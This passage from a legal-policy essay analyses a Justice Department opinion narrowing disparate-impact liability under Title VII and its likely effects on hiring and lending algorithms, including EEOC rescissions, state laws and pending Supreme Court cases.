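The Title VI repeals are the most complete. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals could not sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so only agencies could enforce the rules against it. Once an agency deletes its rule, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI against the organisations that agency funds.

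In lending, a refused borrower could still argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact, but would have to persuade a court that both the CFPB and the Justice Department are wrong. Mortgage borrowers are in a stronger position because they can also sue under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that law in 2015, and no agency can overrule that decision.

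Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The Justice Department cannot repeal a statute, so it has proposed a new reading of it in an opinion. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion binds only the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all federal agencies. Courts don't have to follow it, and workers can still sue. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion also leaves state-law claims in place.

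### The constitutional argument

The Office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. The government may not discriminate by race or pressure anyone else to do so. The Office believes that liability for effects alone creates this pressure, because an employer who can be sued over a gap between races will track its outcomes by race and make different decisions because of race until the gap closes.

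The Office argues that the pressure would be constant because almost any requirement affects some group more than others. It relies on Heriot's *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), which makes this argument about job qualifications. The claim is true if any gap counts, but the four-fifths rule and tests of statistical significance exist to filter out small gaps.

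The Office's main example is *Ricci*, the 2009 case in which New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outscored Black and Hispanic ones. In the Office's view, the city could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact lawsuit, or discard them and deny people promotions because of race. The Supreme Court ruled against the city under Title VII without deciding whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional. Justice Scalia wrote separately that these provisions "place a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would have to face the constitutional question sooner or later. On the day the Office released its opinion, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) called the question "now primed for resolution" by a very different Supreme Court.

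The Office takes its solution from a newer voting case. In 1982 Congress amended Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act so that voters could challenge practices with discriminatory results without proving intent. Lower courts later found that Louisiana's congressional map, which had one mostly Black district, probably violated Section 2, and the state added a second. Other voters challenged the new map. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Supreme Court sided with them and held that Section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the majority had turned a test of effects into a test of purpose.

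The Office wants to read Title VII in the same way. Disparate impact would remain as what Scalia called "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. A gap in outcomes would be evidence that someone might have intended it.

*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with this reading. The Supreme Court accepted that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against the company. The Office replies that the finding about purpose was doubtful, because the company had kept Black workers in its worst jobs and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. That is a fair point about Duke Power, but the Court did not rely on it. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the Act at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

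*Ricci* also supports the argument less than it seems to. New Haven lost because it had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office acknowledges this, and infers that the doctrine pushes employers to make decisions based on race even when they face no real risk of liability. But the outcome shows that Title VII already penalises employers who do this.

Pauline Kim, who in 2017 called the doctrine a poor fit for algorithms, now defends its constitutionality with fellow law professor Olatunde Johnson. In the abstract printed in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they object that Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality and that the Office has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The earlier interviews with US lenders support their second objection. Although the lenders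 were regularly examined for disparate impact, which put them under more pressure than most employers, many refused to give up any accuracy to narrow a gap between groups, and many kept racial data from their modellers.

*Callais* is the strongest part of the Office's case. Banks and colleagues, who oppose the Office's opinion, point out that the *Callais* decision does not by its terms affect Title VII. But they call the 1982 amendment perhaps the clearest instruction Congress has ever given to pay attention to racial effects. If the Court could narrow that amendment, they see no obvious reason why it would spare employment law.

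### The three corrections

The Office proposes one change for each step of the legal test. It treats all three as necessary to keep Title VII constitutional.

At the second step, an employer would have to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office would presume that common requirements, including background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation, are related to the job. Duke Power's diploma requirement and aptitude tests would probably have met this standard, because a vice president testified that the company expected them to improve the workforce. To win, the Black workers would then have had to prove intent to discriminate, which they failed to do at trial, or show that the company had refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

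The Office also rejects the EEOC's rules for validating a test, which means showing that it predicts or measures performance. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance, and the Office considers this far more than Title VII requires. In a footnote, it also objects that employers often can't know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they study it, so the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost everything.

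At the first step, a plaintiff would have to allege, and later prove, that one particular practice caused the gap, rather than the employer's other practices or something outside the company. It is unclear how this would apply to a model that reflects unequal circumstances. The résumé scorer described earlier, for example, shortlisted 46 percent of men and 34 percent of women because it penalised career gaps. The employer could argue that unequal childcare caused the difference. A plaintiff could answer that career gaps reduced women's chances of an interview only because the scorer penalised them. The Office doesn't explain how to choose between these accounts. It also doesn't discuss the provision of the 1991 Act that allows a challenge to a whole process whose elements cannot be separated, which a plaintiff suing over a complex model would most need.

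At the third step, the plaintiff's alternative would have to be "equally effective" in serving the employer's goals, counting costs and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the plaintiff would lose. The Office takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove*, which is weak authority because Congress told courts in 1991 to judge alternatives by the law as it stood the day before that decision. *Wards Cove* was quoting an earlier opinion, from 1988, but that opinion lacked a majority.

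This correction would eliminate many of the alternatives lenders have found. In the earlier example of a lender's search, one candidate raised the impact ratio from 0.78 to 0.86 but was 0.9 points less accurate than the baseline. If these were hiring models, the candidate would not count as an alternative because of that loss. Upstart and its monitor argued for more than three years about whether a 4.8-point loss on Upstart's error score mattered. Under the Office's standard, a reasonable argument would be enough for the company to win.

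### The consequence for accurate models

The Office doesn't mention algorithms, but the most likely effect on them is that predictive accuracy would usually be a complete defence at the second step. Suppose half of all applicants would do a job well, compared with 52 percent of those a model selects. The model is helpful, so the employer would probably pass, even if the model selected group B at half the rate of group A. The prejudiced ratings in the first hiring example would also be harder to challenge, because an employer can rationally rely on its own supervisors' records without checking them.

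The change would matter less for a model that accurately predicts the right outcome, because an employer already has a strong defence if groups really differ in qualifications. The Office's reading would mostly protect models that have a slightly less accurate alternative, and models that Barocas and Selbst called "not good enough" because their data were faulty or their inputs lacked detail.

A plaintiff could still win by offering an equally accurate alternative, but would need the training data to find one. The Workday plaintiffs could not even get the applicant records from the company. Under the Office's reading, plaintiffs would also need specific facts about what caused the gap before they could ask a court for any records.

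The focus on intent is also hard to apply to machine learning models. Banks and colleagues quote Chiraag Bains, who wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2024 that machines are not capable of intent. A court would therefore have to look for intent in the people who built or bought the model. Banks and colleagues doubt that this can work for complex systems, because nobody can explain such a system's behaviour in a way that shows what its developers wanted.

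The Office says a court may suspect an employer of intending a disparity if the employer refuses an alternative that has less disparate impact and no disadvantages. This would probably discourage employers from looking for alternatives, because a company that finds an equally accurate model with a smaller gap and rejects it creates evidence of intent that it could have avoided by not searching. Soon after the opinion appeared, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that it could complicate employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their applicant screening for unintentional bias.

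Banks and colleagues think disparate-impact law needs strengthening because greater accuracy may now come with larger disparities, as models get better at detecting real inequalities that predict an outcome. In the 1960s and 1970s, they write, barriers such as Duke Power's produced both mistakes and disparities, so removing a barrier often made hiring both fairer and more accurate. Their concern is plausible when the label is sound, but the hospital algorithm shows the risk of assuming it is. Changing its label reduced the disparity and improved predictions of illness.

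### Is choosing a fairer model disparate treatment?

A company that tests for disparities may take a legal risk by acting on the results. Banks and colleagues give the example of an employer that finds its screening model selects far more white applicants than Black ones. They warn that if the employer retrains the model on reweighted data, as Amsterdam did, or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap, a court following *Ricci* could treat the change as racial discrimination.

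Legal scholars disagree about how the law applies to methods for making algorithms fairer. Banks and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who expected the law to treat most of these methods as affirmative action. Banks and colleagues also cite a 2022 article by Kim, who argued that using racial data to correct a model does not classify anyone by race, so it should not trigger the strict review that courts apply to racial classifications.

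The best argument on Kim's side is that an employer can switch models before any applicant has earned a result. Suppose an employer has 460 places for 800 applicants from group A and 200 from group B. Under its first model, 400 places would go to A and 60 to B. Before using it, the employer finds an equally accurate model under which 380 places would go to A and 80 to B, and chooses that one partly because the gap between the groups' selection rates is smaller. The new model applies the same rule to everyone and doesn't use race. Twenty fewer members of A will get a place than under the first model, but none of them loses a result they had already earned.

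Banks and colleagues note that courts might limit *Ricci* to situations like that of the New Haven firefighters, who had prepared for months, taken the exam and passed. The Supreme Court wrote in *Ricci* that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

The Office takes a stricter view, that even a neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance at one group's expense. Because this test depends on the employer's motive, choosing the model early would not help. The Office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions to a Virginia high school. That dissent is not law, though *Callais* suggests that more justices may now agree with it.

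But such a broad rule is hard to reconcile with the Office's own third step, under which an employer would still be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. The employer can avoid that liability only by adopting the alternative, and the smaller disparity may be its only reason to switch. If switching for that reason were always disparate treatment, the employer would break the law whichever model it chose. The Office's reading therefore makes sense only if an employer may choose between equally effective models based on their disparities.

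The legal risk probably increases with how directly a company uses race. Comparing outcomes by group should be safe because it involves no decision about any individual, though the Office dislikes the incentive behind it. Choosing between equally accurate models before using either is probably lawful under current precedent. Giving up accuracy to narrow the gap between groups is riskier, because the company can no longer say the model is as good for its business. The legality of reweighting training data by race is uncertain, because race affects how the model learns but not how it treats an applicant. Setting a lower cutoff for one race is clearly illegal, and the 1991 Act explicitly bans it for employment tests.

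### The next Supreme Court case

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions to four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, and its ruling may affect this question. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, explains that students who score high enough on standardised tests enter a lottery for places, and that students at more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American students are concentrated at the more affluent schools. A group of parents says the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian American students.

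Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans still made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who challenge a neutral policy as intentional discrimination must show that their group made up a smaller share of those selected than of applicants.

The answer could determine who may object to a fairer model. In the example with 460 places, group A makes up 80 percent of the applicants and would still get 83 percent of the places under the second model. A has no grounds to object if courts compare its share of the places with its share of the applicants. But if they compare its places with the number it would have received under the first model, A has lost 20 and could then argue that the employer intended the loss.

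The case is about a public school system and the Constitution, which does not directly bind private employers. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could still affect how the doctrine works in employment. The civil rights group PRRAC (2026) says the county's policy could survive even if the parents win on this point, but worries that the justices will go beyond the question they agreed to decide.

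### Who can still enforce the doctrine

The EEOC has been withdrawing its own guidance. In June 2026 it voted to rescind its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, effective July 6, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers* (2026). It later voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records, which had warned employers that screening out people with records could have a disparate impact. In December it approved a final rule rescinding the federal guidelines on employee selection, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports. The four-fifths rule comes from those guidelines, but courts can still consider impact ratios and significance tests as evidence because the rule was never part of Title VII.

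On December 8 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Losing this data may matter more than losing a rule of thumb. The plaintiffs in the Workday case had recently won access to demographic reports that the company filed with the government. Such reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't show whom a model rejected, but they are among the few figures that exist for almost every large employer.

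Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and judges remain bound by the statute and by *Griggs*. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether the Office's reading is correct. That reading does not cover the largest current claim over hiring software, the Workday collective action, which is about age. The Office set age discrimination aside because the Constitution does not treat age as it treats race. The plaintiffs' proposed class claims over race and sex are more vulnerable to the Office's argument.

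State law is the other main source of enforcement. California's anti-discrimination law is in force, and the judge in the Workday case allowed a disability claim under it two weeks after the Office's opinion. New York City's audit law also remains in force and has its own formula for impact ratios, so it doesn't depend on the federal guidelines.

Several states collect some of the data that the EEOC is giving up. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, New Jersey and New York City as requiring some form of demographic reporting, and the firm expects others to follow. Illinois ties its requirement to the federal report, so ending that report may make it unclear which companies still have to file there.

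Federal agencies cannot repeal these state and city laws, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds states as well as the federal government. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument that liability for racial effects pressures employers to discriminate, employers could use that argument against state laws too, at least in cases about race.
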